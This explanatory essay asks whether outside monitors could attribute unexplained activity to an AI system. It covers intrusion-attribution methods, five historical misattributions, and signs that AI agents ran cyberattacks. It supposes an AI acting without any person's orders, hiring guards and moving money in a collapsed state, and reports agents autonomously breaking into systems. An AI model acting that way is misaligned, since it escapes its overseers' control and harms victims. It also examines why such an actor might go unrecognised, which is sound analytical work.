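# Could outside monitors recognize an AI system as the actor behind unexplained activity?

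## How do investigators decide who is behind an activity?

Attribution is a judgement, made with a stated level of confidence, about who or what is behind an activity. Police forces attribute crimes, intelligence agencies attribute sabotage, and security companies attribute computer network break-ins. They mostly do this by comparing what the activity left behind with what known kinds of actor leave. Those kinds are human, such as states, militias, criminal groups and scammers, and for most of the history of attribution nobody had a reason to consider others.

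That habit is harder to rely on when an AI system, without instructions from any person, pays people in a collapsed state to rent buildings, guard equipment and move money. A collapsed state here means a country whose government can no longer police, register, investigate or prosecute over much of its territory. The people it pays may take instructions by text message or through a local broker, and each of them does fairly ordinary work. Someone abroad might then notice a guarded warehouse that no local faction claims, or steady wages with no visible business behind them. Could that observer work out that the employer is an AI system?

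Outside monitors, such as threat analysts, open-source investigators and UN experts, have no authority over the place or system they observe. They cannot search a warehouse or force a bank to hand over its records. Their inquiry starts with an anomaly, an observed event or pattern that current explanations do not account for. They usually respond by matching it to an actor type, a category of actor that analysts already use.

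The terms "AI-run operation" and "AI actor" are easy to confuse. In an AI-run operation, an AI system chooses and executes the steps, whether or not a person ordered the operation. An AI actor is an AI system that follows a course of action no person ordered, even if people carry out parts of it. A fraud gang that sets an agent (an AI model with tools that let it take many steps towards a goal) to work on its victims is running an AI-run operation. The employer of the warehouse guards is an AI actor.

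Asking whether an AI was behind an activity involves three separate questions: whether an AI system ran the activity, whose system it was, and whether a person ordered what it did. Evidence that answers one of these may not help answer the other two.

One of the seven incidents in *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, the security company Tenable's review of attacks involving AI agents, is an intrusion aimed at Taiwan. Knowing that agents did the work did not identify whose agents they were. For that, another company, Dream Security, used other evidence from a 160-megabyte archive it analysed. The operators' internal messages were in Simplified Chinese, the stolen government data was in Traditional Chinese, and the order of the targets (a government portal, the nuclear safety agency, then the energy sector) fitted China's known intelligence priorities. Tenable cautions that the attribution to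 China rests on this single source. The messages also suggest that people were around the system, but they do not by themselves establish whether an officer chose the nuclear agency or the software reached it while working down a list of its own.

### Four corners and a cluster

Analysts of computer intrusions have described their method in unusual detail, so their field is a useful example of how attribution works. Many of them start from *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013). Its basic unit is the event, a single step in which an adversary uses a capability over some infrastructure against a victim. These four elements are the corners of the diamond. The capability covers tools and techniques, even simple ones like guessing passwords by hand. The infrastructure is whatever the adversary acts through, such as internet addresses, email accounts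 and hijacked machines. Analysts almost never know all four elements at the start, and they generally identify the adversary last.

Analysts fill in the diagram by moving along the lines between its corners, which they call pivoting. For example, they can trace a malicious file to the server it contacts, and then trace that server to other victims. The basic diagram has five lines, but none directly connects the victim to the adversary, so an analyst who starts from the victim has to go through the tools or the infrastructure first.

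The collapsed-state case does not fit this diagram well. Nobody has lost anything, so there may be no victim, but the infrastructure of leases, phones, accounts and guards is in plain view. Caltagirone and colleagues distinguish infrastructure that the adversary owns from infrastructure that an intermediary controls, knowingly or not, and they warn that a victim will typically take the intermediary's machines for the adversary. They had hijacked computers and compromised accounts in mind, but a hired guard is in much the same position because he is what an observer sees first.

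The model also divides the adversary into the operator, the person or people who carry out the intrusion, and the customer, whoever stands to benefit from it. An AI-run operation with a gang behind it roughly fits this division if software can count as an operator. An AI acting on its own has no customer, or is its own customer. The model's first axiom allows for this, because it requires only an adversary taking a step towards an intended goal. The next axiom, though, lists adversaries as insiders, outsiders, individuals, groups and organizations, and in 2013 there was no obvious reason to extend the list.

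A single event gives an analyst little to go on, so the next move is to group events. The analyst picks the features that matter for the question at hand, gives each a weight, and puts together the events that share enough of them. Caltagirone and colleagues call the result an activity group. Activity cluster is the term that will serve here: a set of incidents that analysts judge to share an operator, before they name that operator. Formally, the analyst supplies a function with the problem to solve (PR), the weighted features chosen for it (FV) and the set of events and chains of events (ET), and gets groups back:

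AGC(PR, FV, ET) → {AG₁, AG₂, …, AGₙ}

The worked example has 17 events and chains. The rule joins two chains if they go through the same three steps in the same order and share an internet address and a malicious file with at least medium confidence. This produces three groups and leaves two events and one chain ungrouped.

An unfamiliar actor would first show up among those leftover events. Analysts choose whether their grouping rules permit outliers or force every event into a group, and an analyst who forces everything in will never have an anomaly to explain. Loose rules carry the opposite danger, which the same paper describes. When two unrelated intruders use the same public tool or rent space on the same server, an analyst may group them together, and the misplaced events then help define the group and draw in more events that don't belong. Commercial AI models are shared tools of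 this sort. So many customers use the same few models that finding the same one in two incidents is weak evidence that one operator was behind both.

Rid and Buchanan (2014) suspect in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that the notation implies more precision than is warranted. *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* leaves the choice of the best features to later research. In practice, a person decides which similarities count.

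### From a number to a name

Unit 42, the threat-intelligence team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, has published its rules for turning a cluster of related events into a named group. It normally wants at least two related events before it opens a cluster. In its example, a bank receives a phishing email with a malicious file attached, another financial institution reports an infection with the same file, and a blog post links that file to a suspected phishing campaign. Analysts can open a cluster without knowing who is responsible. They give it a label such as CL-STA-0001, where the middle tag records their assessment of the motive: STA for state-sponsored, CRI for crime, MIX for a mixture, and UNK for unknown.

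The team watches a cluster of activity for at least six months and maps it onto the Diamond Model before it may promote the cluster to a temporary group, which means the team is confident that a single actor is responsible. An exceptional amount of good data can shorten the wait. To give the group a proper name, the team needs high confidence, strong evidence from several reliable sources, and multiple tracked items at each of the model's four corners. A review board also goes over the findings.

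Unit 42 has to know a group's motivation before it will name the group. An AI actor whose purposes were neither criminal nor a state's could therefore stay under UNK, the tag for unknown motivation, for as long as analysts tracked it. That tag would be accurate, but analysts are supposed to identify the motive, and the only other tags available are state, crime, or a mix of the two.

Mandiant, a security firm that is now part of Google, uses the prefix UNC, for "uncategorized", in a similar way. Collier and Ronis describe an example in *Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution* (2023). After the 2020 compromise of the software company SolarWinds, Mandiant quickly published what it knew about a cluster of activity it labelled UNC2452. Many months later, it merged the cluster with APT29, a group it already tracked. In the meantime, defenders had usable information and analysts did not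 have to guess who was responsible.

Investigators can assign a cluster of activity only to a category on their list, and one current list is public. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) introduced two-word names in which the second word gives the category: CASTLE for China, ION for Iran, NEPTUNE for North Korea, RELIC for Russia and COMET for cybercriminals. APT29, for example, is now ICE RELIC. All 36 groups in the table that Google added on 30 July have one of those five words in their names. Google presents the five as a sample. It chooses a group's category, which may be a motive, an origin or a type of activity, by what matters most for defence and response. A word for AI actors would fit this scheme, but the published names do not include one. A cluster too new to place stays UNC (uncategorized).

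### How, what, who and why

Rid and Buchanan divide the work of naming a group into three levels. On the technical level, investigators find out how the intruder got in, including the flaw, program and servers used. On the operational level, they reconstruct the operation's overall architecture and the attacker's profile. On the strategic level, they decide who is responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to increase from the technical level to the strategic. Forensic traces can show how the intruder got in, but to establish a motive investigators must form and test hypotheses, and their conclusion may contain a good deal of assumption.

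Investigators infer the type of actor from what was taken and who would want it. Stolen credit card numbers point to organized crime, stolen product designs to companies in countries that practise economic espionage, and stolen military plans to an intelligence service. This works because analysts have a fair idea of what criminals, competitors and spies want, but they have no comparable experience with what an AI actor would want.

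Investigators can rarely identify who is ultimately responsible from technical evidence alone. Intelligence officers use the term "aperture" for the range of sources they can bring to a case. In 1998 American investigators discovered a large set of intrusions into the Pentagon, NASA and other bodies, which became known as Moonlight Maze. According to Rid and Buchanan, they began with digital forensics, then added intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspect buildings, which they checked for signs that communications equipment had recently been installed. This wider range of evidence allowed them to attribute the breaches to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

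Investigators often link technical evidence to an organization by first identifying a person. A researcher at the security company CrowdStrike used registration data to trace the online handle "cpyy" to a man called Chen Ping, found his photo albums, and used details in a folder called "office" to locate the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese military unit. If the actor were an AI, investigators might trace a payment to a guard and the guard to a broker, but get no further.

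Collier and Ronis describe nearly the same three levels from inside a company, but they hold that nobody can reach the higher levels without first linking technical indicators such as addresses and domains. Rid and Buchanan allow that an inquiry may start at the top, from the political context or even from intuition. Both can be right, because an inquiry can start with a suspicion drawn from context and still need technical evidence to prove it. A monitor of a collapsed state, though, will often have to start from the context and may never get any technical evidence. Its conclusions will then depend heavily on expectations about who operates in the region. Rid and Buchanan illustrate the danger with a hypothetical case in which Saudi investigators find that local Shia activists sabotaged an oil company. The investigators could be tempted to conclude that Iran had tasked the activists, whether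 or not the evidence went that far.

There are few investigators, so how much effort an incident gets often depends on the damage it causes or threatens. An intrusion with no obvious damage may never be investigated. The same may be true of a rented warehouse with two guards outside, because it has harmed nobody.

In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin (2016) distinguishes attribution to a machine, to the human operator, and to the party ultimately responsible. Which of them matters depends on what the decision-maker wants to do. A network defender who has to block an address only needs to identify the machine, while a government weighing sanctions needs to identify the responsible party. Lin adds that this last judgement draws heavily on law and policy as well as fact. AI-run operations don't fit the second category, which refers to a person at a keyboard. An investigator could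 identify the machine correctly, find no human operator, and still not know whether a person had ordered the operation.

### Letting explanations compete

Besides deciding which incidents belong together, investigators have to decide which explanation of them is right. Intelligence analysts have a standard tool for this, which Richards Heuer set out in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. Heuer complains that analysts pick the answer that seems most likely, check whether the evidence fits it, and stop when it does. The evidence usually does fit, because it would also fit several other answers.

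His remedy has eight steps and centres on a matrix. The analyst lists the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then works row by row, judging how well each item fits every hypothesis. Only then does the analyst read down the columns to reject hypotheses, giving little weight to how many points favour each one. One solid inconsistency may be enough to discard a hypothesis.

Evidence is more useful the better it separates the hypotheses, a property Heuer calls diagnosticity. A doctor can learn from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but very little about which illness it is. A likelihood ratio measures diagnosticity as how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. If a fever is equally probable with two diseases, the ratio is 1 and the fever does not help the doctor choose between them.

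Here is a small invented matrix for the warehouse. C means consistent with the hypothesis and I means inconsistent.

| Evidence | Foreign state | Militia | Criminal group | AI actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages arrive through brokers who do not know the payer | C | C | C | C |
| In six months the employer has not taxed, recruited fighters or claimed territory | C | I | C | C |
| Money comes in, and no goods, ransoms or fraud proceeds go out | C | C | I | C |
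| No official or equipment of any government has appeared | I (weak) | C | C | C |

Suppose the team never thought of the last column, the AI system. The brokers don't help it choose between the three remaining explanations, since every kind of employer might use them. Each explanation has one mark against it, and the mark against the foreign state is the weakest, because a state working covertly would keep its officials away. The team therefore reports a probable covert state operation. It has followed the procedure correctly, but its conclusion is wrong if the employer is an AI system. Heuer writes that people who do not generate the correct hypothesis "obviously" will not get the correct answer.

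The procedure has a partial safeguard. It starts with a brainstorming session in which analysts with different backgrounds are supposed to list every possibility, however remote, before anyone judges likelihood. Heuer also distinguishes a disproved hypothesis, which has evidence against it, from an unproven one, which only lacks evidence for it. He wants analysts to keep unproven hypotheses on the list, since nobody looks for evidence of an explanation that has already been rejected. But he considers more than seven hypotheses hard to manage, and a busy team will fill those places with actors it has met before.

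Adding the column is also not enough to make the AI explanation a good one. It has no marks against it in the table, partly because so little is known about what an AI employer would avoid doing. When a hypothesis is compatible with any observation, the lack of evidence against it does not support it. To test the AI explanation, the analyst would have to write down something that the AI actor should do and the covert state should not, or the reverse, and then look for it.

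### How sure, and of what

Investigators attach a confidence level to an attribution, and often to the separate findings behind it. In the Diamond Model, each feature of an event has its own confidence value, which Caltagirone and colleagues deliberately leave for users to define. Unit 42 grades its material with the Admiralty System, which scores a source's reliability from A to F and, separately, the credibility of the information from 1 to 6. By default, Unit 42 gives its own monitoring data an A for reliability. It gives an internet address a default credibility of 4, "doubtfully true", because one address can host many unrelated services and quickly pass to a different user. An item rated A2 has much more influence on an attribution than one rated C3.

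Companies use a few fixed labels for their overall judgement. Google Threat Intelligence's *Suspected Attribution* uses "Confirmed" for full confidence that activity belongs to a particular group, "Suspected" for high or moderate confidence in a link, and "Possible Association" for low confidence. Collier and Ronis add that confidence depends on how specific the claim is. A team may be highly confident that a Russian state sponsor was behind an operation but much less confident about which Russian group carried it out.

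A team could be highly confident that a set of payments had one paymaster and still have no good basis for saying what the paymaster was. Confidence labels rate the link between new activity and a group investigators already know about. They don't measure whether the list of known groups is complete, and readers can easily mistake "high confidence" in a match for confidence that nothing outside the list could explain the facts.

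### Where the AI system goes in the file

Threat-intelligence teams have attributed several operations in which AI agents did much of the work. In the second quarter of 2026, an attacker broke into an organization's cloud systems and combined an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written playbooks into an automated pipeline for harvesting credentials. According to CyberInsider's report on findings by Google's researchers, the agents managed scans, fixed errors and changed internet addresses without continuous human input. The campaign took less than six hours. *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, in The National CIO Review, describes the attacker as a suspected financially motivated actor. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an operation against around thirty organizations, in which agents running on its own model automated some 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The company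 attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

In both cases, investigators treated the AI system as a tool, which the Diamond Model calls a capability, and identified a familiar type of actor as the adversary. That is sensible when a person wrote the instructions, as somebody evidently did in the cloud intrusion. But the label "financially motivated" is based on the theft of credentials, and the theft would look the same if an AI agent had stolen them for a purpose of its own. Evidence about the instructions would distinguish the two possibilities, but victims and outside analysts often do not have it.

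Practitioners see that AI is straining attribution methods, but they mostly worry about identifying the human actor behind an AI-assisted attack rather than recognizing an AI system as the actor. In IT Brew's *AI is complicating cyber attribution*, Joe Saunders of RunSafe Security expects AI to make false flags easier, meaning evidence planted to make one actor's work look like another's, because a convincing imitation used to take expertise and money. Alon Noy of Astelia thinks AI-assisted attacks may shift attention from attribution to detection and prevention, though he still wants the culprit found. Sherrod DeGrippo of Unit 42 comes closest to the question of AI actors when she says her field may need to examine "how we are assigning actor attribution", but she too is talking about attacks in which AI assists someone.

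In a collapsed state, the monitor is more likely to be a conflict researcher than a malware analyst, and conflict researchers have their own categories. The Armed Conflict Location & Event Data project (ACLED) records individual events of political violence and unrest and classifies the participants by type, including state forces, rebel groups, political militias, identity militias, rioters, protesters and civilians. If reports of an attack do not identify the attackers, the coder can enter an "Unidentified Armed Group" for that country. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program divides organized violence into fighting that involves a government, fighting between organized groups, and attacks on civilians by governments or organized groups.

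Like UNC, "Unidentified" lets a coder record an event without guessing who did it. But the label is narrow, because a coder who uses it has already decided that an armed group was responsible. Both projects centre on violence or unrest, so their coders would not normally record a lease, a payroll or a guard who never fires his weapon.

Investigators still normally match activity to known types of actor, partly because it is fast. Once an analyst recognizes a tool or a routine, they can use everything already known about the group to predict its next move. Matching also makes different people's work comparable. Microsoft and CrowdStrike have begun to pair their separate names for the same hacking groups, Greg Otto reported for CyberScoop, and Google and Unit 42 have agreed to contribute. Knowing the type of actor also leads to a response, since police deal with criminal groups and diplomats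 deal with foreign states. Collier and Ronis advise security teams to pursue attribution only as far as it changes what they can do.

This comparison depends on the true type of actor being on the list. Investigators have sometimes named the wrong type even when the right one was listed. When the right one is missing, the comparison still produces a nearest match, with a name, a confidence label and an agency to call. The best alternative is to give the activity a cluster number and leave the actor unidentified, which someone must be willing to do.

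## When have investigators named the wrong kind of actor?

Investigators rarely publish a formal attribution and then withdraw it. More often, officials, researchers or journalists start with a suspicion and drop it when better evidence comes in. Five cases between 1998 and 2026 have good records of what people saw, whom they first suspected and what changed their minds.

### Solar Sunrise, 1998

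In early February 1998, intruders began breaking into unclassified US military computers through a known flaw in the Solaris 2.4 operating system. The investigation was code-named Solar Sunrise. The National Security Archive (2023), which published documents from it, reports that by 25 February the FBI knew of at least 11 compromised Defense Department systems. John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, called the intrusions "the most organized and systematic attack" the Pentagon had seen.

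Many officials suspected Iraq. The United States was sending about 2,000 Marines to the Persian Gulf in a dispute over weapons inspections, and the compromised systems handled logistics, administration and accounting, which the military needs in order to deploy. Investigators also traced some of the activity through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq. According to World Tribune's *Cyber-war?* (2000), Edgar Adamson, who headed the US bureau of Interpol, later told a House subcommittee that the timing and the Middle Eastern provider had led many military officials to suspect Iraqi information warfare.

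The suspicion never became a formal accusation, and it weakened fairly quickly. *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* (Kozaryn, 1998) reports Hamre saying afterwards that officials were convinced after about a week that it was "probably hackers", though the overseas link kept them from being sure. On 25 February he said publicly that the trail suggested one hacker or a small number, probably based in the United States. He still could not rule out Iraqis, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Says Its Computers Hit by Hackers* (1998).

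Federal agents searched the homes of two teenagers in California that same day, 22 days after the Air Force had notified the FBI. FBI director Freeh wrote in *Items Proposed for Dissemination to the NSC* (1998) that the search warrant rested partly on a court-ordered wiretap of data traffic. Both teenagers confessed in front of their parents and gave agents information about a third person, in Israel. The Department of Justice's *Israeli Citizen Arrested in Israel for Hacking* (1998) announced the arrest of Ehud Tenebaum on 18 March and reported no indication of a state-sponsored campaign. Tenebaum eventually pleaded guilty, according to InfoSec News' *Pentagon hacker 'Analyzer' pleads guilty*.

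### Mirai and the Dyn outage, 2016

On 21 October 2016, many people in the United States and Europe could not reach Twitter, Netflix, PayPal and other large sites. Junk traffic had overwhelmed Dyn, a company whose servers translate website names into internet addresses. Much of the traffic came from devices infected with Mirai, a program that took over cameras, video recorders and routers that still had their factory-set passwords and joined them into a botnet, a network of machines under one controller.

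Many commentators suspected a state, usually Russia, though no government formally blamed another. The presidential election was 18 days away, and two weeks earlier US intelligence agencies had accused Russia of hacking political organizations. The attack's scale also seemed to fit a state. In September, the security writer Bruce Schneier had warned that someone, probably a large state, was testing how to take down the companies that keep the internet running. However, he did not think a government was behind the Dyn attack.

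Within days, the threat-intelligence company Flashpoint reached a different conclusion, assessing with moderate confidence that the attackers came from the English-language hacking forums where Mirai's source code had appeared weeks earlier. The same infrastructure had also been used to attack a video game company, a target Flashpoint thought a state or political activists were unlikely to choose.

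Confirmation took more than four years. Three young men pleaded guilty in 2017 to creating Mirai, but prosecutors did not charge them with the Dyn attack, and by the time of that attack anyone could have used the published code. In December 2020, the Justice Department announced a guilty plea from someone who had been a minor in 2016. That person and others had been trying to knock Sony's PlayStation Network offline, and the damage to Dyn's other customers was a side effect.

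### Olympic Destroyer, 2018

Malicious software disrupted the website, wireless network and other systems of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, during the opening ceremony on 9 February 2018. Researchers at Cisco named the software Olympic Destroyer. It was a wiper, a program that makes computers unusable by destroying data.

Several companies compared the code with earlier malware and found similarities that pointed to different countries. Some fragments resembled the tools of Chinese groups, and other features resembled earlier attacks that governments had blamed on Russia. The most striking match was with Lazarus, a North Korean group. Programs built with Microsoft's programming tools contain a hidden record of those tools, called the Rich header. The header in one Olympic Destroyer file exactly matched the header in a Lazarus wiper. North Korea was also a plausible suspect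 because Lazarus had a history of destructive attacks on South Korean targets.

Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then checked the header against the rest of the file. The header described a version of the build tools too old to have produced the program, so somebody had copied it in. They published this finding in March, about four weeks after the attack. The finding removed the best evidence that North Korea was responsible, but it didn't establish who had planted the header.

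By then *The Washington Post* had reported, citing unnamed US officials, that Russian military intelligence was responsible and had tried to make the attack look North Korean. In October 2020, US prosecutors indicted six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other operations. No court has tested the charge. The people who blamed North Korea were right that the actor was a state but named the wrong one.

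### PromptLock, 2025

In late August 2025, Anton Cherepanov of the security company ESET found an unusual program on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking. Otto dates the find to 25 August, and Bloomberg Law's *Flagged AI-Powered Ransomware Was NYU’s Work* (2025) dates it to the next morning. The program contained prompts for one of OpenAI's open-weight models, whose parameters are public, so anyone with suitable computers can run them. The model turned the prompts into scripts that searched a computer's files, copied some out and encrypted others.

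ESET (2025) announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, software that locks up a victim's data for payment, and called it PromptLock. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the initial belief was that criminals had made it. That was a natural assumption, since the program behaved like ransomware and ESET's Cherepanov knew nothing about its origin except that someone had uploaded it in the United States. But ESET had been fairly careful. Its announcement on 27 August already described PromptLock as a proof of concept. It had seen no attacks using the program, and a function for destroying data seemed unfinished.

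The program was a prototype from New York University's engineering school. Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) built it to find out whether a language model could run a ransomware attack from start to finish, as they describe in *Ransomware 3.0*. They had uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing. After they contacted ESET, the company added a correction dated 3 September, about a week after its announcement. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* gives the gap as two days.

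ESET was right that an AI model was doing the work, but this did not help it find out whose program it was. Raz and colleagues name three kinds of attacker who might use such a system: opportunistic individuals or small groups, criminal gangs, and state-aligned actors. The code would have been consistent with any of them, as well as with the academics who wrote it.

### VoidLink, 2026

In December 2025, researchers at the security company Check Point began studying VoidLink, a collection of malicious tools for Linux machines, particularly those in the cloud. It had components for hiding deep inside the operating system and more than 30 plugins for use after a break-in. Check Point Research (2026) says its researchers initially thought VoidLink was a coordinated effort by several people over months. Cybersecurity Help's *VoidLink malware likely built by a single developer using AI* adds that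 the first assessment described highly skilled, Chinese-speaking developers.

The quality of the software suggested that a team had built it. The developer's own files, which the researchers found in an open directory on a server, at first suggested the same. They included work schedules, coding rules and progress reports for three teams, each using a different programming language. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) acknowledges that, at face value, this evidence pointed to a well-resourced organization.

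The dates did not fit, however. The earliest plan, from 27 November, set out 20 weeks of work, and the source code was presented as the product of 30. But a test report from 4 December, only a week later, described a working program of more than 88,000 lines. The directory also held files generated by TRAE, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, that contained parts of the developer's instructions. The three teams existed only in a plan that an AI model had written and then, apparently, carried out. When the researchers gave the same specifications to a model in the same editor, it began to produce similar code.

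Check Point published this revision on 20 January 2026, about a week after its first analysis. The evidence that AI wrote most of the code is strong. The claim that a single person directed it is an inference, which the company called "likely" in January, but it left that word out of its later account. The number of developers also doesn't establish what type of actor was behind VoidLink, since one person with an AI assistant could be working for a gang, for a government or independently.

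### Where the reasoning went wrong

In the Solar Sunrise, Dyn and VoidLink cases, people inferred that the actor had substantial resources because the work looked sophisticated. In the first two cases, they mistook a large effect for one that was difficult to achieve. The Solar Sunrise intruders used a flaw that had been circulating for about a year, and the Mirai code used against Dyn was free to download. An attack can be very disruptive because the target is badly defended or because many other services depend on it, and investigators can infer little about the attacker's budget from either.

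Timing misled people about motive in the Iraq and 2016 election cases. A crisis makes a hostile state more likely to act, so timing is some evidence. But a crisis that lasts for weeks will overlap with a lot of unrelated activity, and officials pay more attention to that activity during the crisis. Hamre noted that people had been trying to get into Pentagon computers every day for years. The political context was more useful in Pyeongchang, where Russia had an obvious grievance because the Olympic authorities had barred its team, over doping, from competing under the national flag.

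Olympic Destroyer is the clearest case of investigators trusting a mark that someone else can copy. A Rich header is a good clue only until someone thinks to fake it. An internet route can mislead in a similar way. The Solar Sunrise intruders' traffic could pass through Emirnet without the intruders being in the Gulf or even trying to frame Iraq. VoidLink's planning documents misled for a different reason. They were real working files, and nobody seems to have written them to deceive an investigator.

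Investigators of PromptLock made the mistake of stopping at the first type of actor that explained the facts. They inferred a criminal because criminals write ransomware. If they had deliberately looked for competing hypotheses, they might have considered security researchers, who also write malicious code and upload it to VirusTotal. ESET came closer by calling the program a proof of concept, but this described the state of the software and left open who had made it. Defense officials did better in 1998, when they kept both hackers and Iraq under consideration for three weeks, even after they had come to favour the hackers.

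### Good work no longer implies a large team

Investigators could once reasonably infer the size of a team from the quality of its software. A large, well-tested program took more hours of skilled work than one person could do in a short time. If such a program appeared soon after work on it began, investigators could conclude that several people had written it and that somebody was probably paying them.

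When developers use coding agents, the hours of work behind a program no longer indicate how many people made it. In Check Point's reconstruction of VoidLink, the developer decided what to build, refined the specifications and tested the results, while the model did almost all the coding. The company says the result resembled what multiple professional teams would have produced before such agents existed.

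The effect on an attribution can be large, as some invented numbers show. The odds of an explanation after seeing a piece of evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose that lone developers write four malware frameworks for every one written by a team, so the odds that a team wrote a given framework start at 1 to 4. Suppose also that a team is 40 times as likely as a lone developer to produce a framework as polished as VoidLink. The odds that a team wrote VoidLink are then 10 to 1. If AI tools make a team only twice as likely to produce such a framework, the odds for the same framework fall to 1 to 2, and a lone developer becomes the better guess.

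Analysts could adjust for this if they knew the new ratio, but it depends on how many capable people use these tools and how good the tools are, and both are changing quickly. A polished program is now weaker evidence of how many people were involved, but it does not suggest a lone developer either, because teams also use AI.

Internal documents have the same weakness. A schedule for three teams was once good evidence that three teams existed, because hardly anyone would write hundreds of detailed tasks for imaginary colleagues, but now a model can produce such a plan in minutes. A person was still giving instructions in the VoidLink case, but the evidence for this came from the files on the server, and no one could have told from the quality of the code whether a person was involved.

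### What corrected the mistakes

Investigators corrected some of these first guesses by matching patterns better, and others only when they got independent evidence. The table separates the two.

| Case | Better reading of the technical evidence | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Sunrise | Officials favoured hackers after about a week | Wiretap and two confessions, 22 days after the FBI was notified |
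| Dyn | Flashpoint pointed to hacking forums within days | Guilty plea, after more than four years |
| Olympic Destroyer | Kaspersky exposed the copied header after about four weeks | Press reports of US intelligence findings after about two weeks, then an untested indictment in 2020 |
| PromptLock | ESET called it a proof of concept almost at once, without identifying its makers | The makers came forward, about a week after the announcement |
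| VoidLink | The software grew faster than its schedule allowed | Files from an exposed server, about a week after the first analysis |

Better analysis usually came first, and it showed that the initial explanation had a problem. Kaspersky found that the header was false and Check Point found that the schedule was wrong, but neither finding alone identified who was responsible.

Flashpoint's assessment of the Dyn attack is a good example of pattern-matching that worked. Without a confession or a seized computer, the company compared the choice of targets with what it knew about states, activists and forum users, and concluded with only moderate confidence that forum users were responsible. Four years later, the guilty plea supported both the type of actor and the connection with gaming. This ordinary method succeeded because Flashpoint was already familiar with the right type of actor.

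The independent evidence often depended on luck or on someone's cooperation. An internet provider in California reportedly first alerted the FBI to the Solar Sunrise hackers after they used its system to attack others, according to Route Fifty's *FBI suspects two teens in DOD systems attack* (1998). The New York researchers had strong reasons to identify themselves. VoidLink's developer left a directory open, and Check Point asks how many other sophisticated programs were built with AI and "left no artifacts to tell".

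Nobody knows how often investigators name the wrong kind of actor, and the rate can't be estimated from these five cases. A mistaken attribution enters the record only if someone later corrects it, and correct attributions that nobody disputes also attract little attention. Errors are probably more likely to go uncorrected where investigators cannot obtain warrants or seize servers, as in many war zones.

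In three of the five cases, the decisive evidence was a person's admission. People were behind all five, whereas OpenAI's agents carried out the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. If no person had ordered an activity, investigators could still question the people hired to help with it, but none of them could confess to planning it. Investigators would then rely much more on records from the system itself, like the files on VoidLink's server.

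## What evidence shows that an AI system ran an operation?

An AI agent that breaks into computers leaves traces in two places. The victim's machines record the requests and commands that arrive. The attacking side holds the prompts and session logs, and if a company runs the model, that company also has its own records of the model's activity, called provider logs. Most investigators see only the victim's records. From these, they have to distinguish an agent from an ordinary script, which doesn't understand what it reads, and from a person, who is much slower.

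### Speed and parallel work

Speed is the easiest sign to measure. In the 2025 espionage operation that Anthropic labels GTG-1002, which targeted around thirty organizations, Anthropic's model made thousands of requests, often several per second. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) treats this pace as proof that the model was working autonomously and not just helping a person who typed each step. Anthropic's first summary gave the rate as thousands of requests per second, but the company corrected it the next day.

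Even the corrected rate is too high for a person typing every request, but a script could match it, since ordinary scanning software easily sends several requests a second. Anthropic could rule out a script because it could see its own model doing the work. A victim who saw only the incoming traffic could have concluded from the rate only that the attack was automated.

Parallel work is also weak evidence of an AI system. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, describes an adversary who used hundreds of AI agents to compromise at least 440 installations of PaperCut, a print-management program, but a large team or a botnet can also attack hundreds of machines at once. The number of internet addresses is even weaker evidence. In an intrusion that the security company Sysdig recorded on 10 May 2026, twelve requests to a cloud service arrived from eleven addresses within 22 seconds.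 The attacker had sent them through Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs small programs in many locations, so a single program could look like many separate sources.

### Commands written during the attack

Sysdig's evidence for an AI agent comes from the commands the attacker ran. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, accepts that sophisticated scripts are also fast and use many addresses. He asks whether somebody wrote the commands beforehand or an AI composed them during the session. His main evidence is eight sessions on one server, lasting 113 seconds in total, in which the attacker copied an internal database.

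The attacker kept using what earlier commands had returned. One command printed a file containing the database password, and later commands used that password. The format of the commands also suggested that a model would read the results. Rows of dashes separated the results, and several commands cut their output to a few dozen lines, which helps a model that can read only a limited amount of text. One block began with a comment in Chinese that Clark translates as "See what else we can do," a note that would be unnecessary in a prepared script.

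A good programmer could produce any one of these signs, as Clark largely concedes. His case rests on their appearing together in under two minutes, and the combination is persuasive. But two of his arguments are weaker than he suggests. He says the attacker guessed that the database had a table called "credential", which a prepared script would not have done. But the attacker had asked for a list of the tables eight seconds earlier and may have read the name there. Clark also says the pace was too fast for a person, but he describes it as sub-second in one sentence and as one block of commands every ten seconds in another. A person pasting in prepared blocks could match the slower pace.

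If agents write new commands for every target, they also make it harder to group incidents. Analysts build activity clusters partly from repeated details, such as the same typing error or the same order of commands. Clark expects those details to vary between targets when an agent composes the attack, so he advises defenders to watch for what an attacker is trying to do, such as reading passwords or copying a database. Almost all intruders share those aims, so spotting them helps a defender notice an attack but does little to identify who is behind it. Variation in tools does not prove that AI was involved either, since skilled people adapt their tools and some malware has long rewritten itself.

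### Dead ends and second attempts

Agents can also keep working on a target long after most people would give up. In October 2026, Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge searched the internet for exposed installations of Cairn, an open-source platform that coordinates AI agents. According to Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars*, he found about two dozen that hackers were using and could watch the agents work. The most prolific hacker had used agents to target more than 1,200 websites, mostly online shops, and the agents had broken into more than 100. Reuters also reviewed the activity and identified several victims, including the farm equipment maker Deere.

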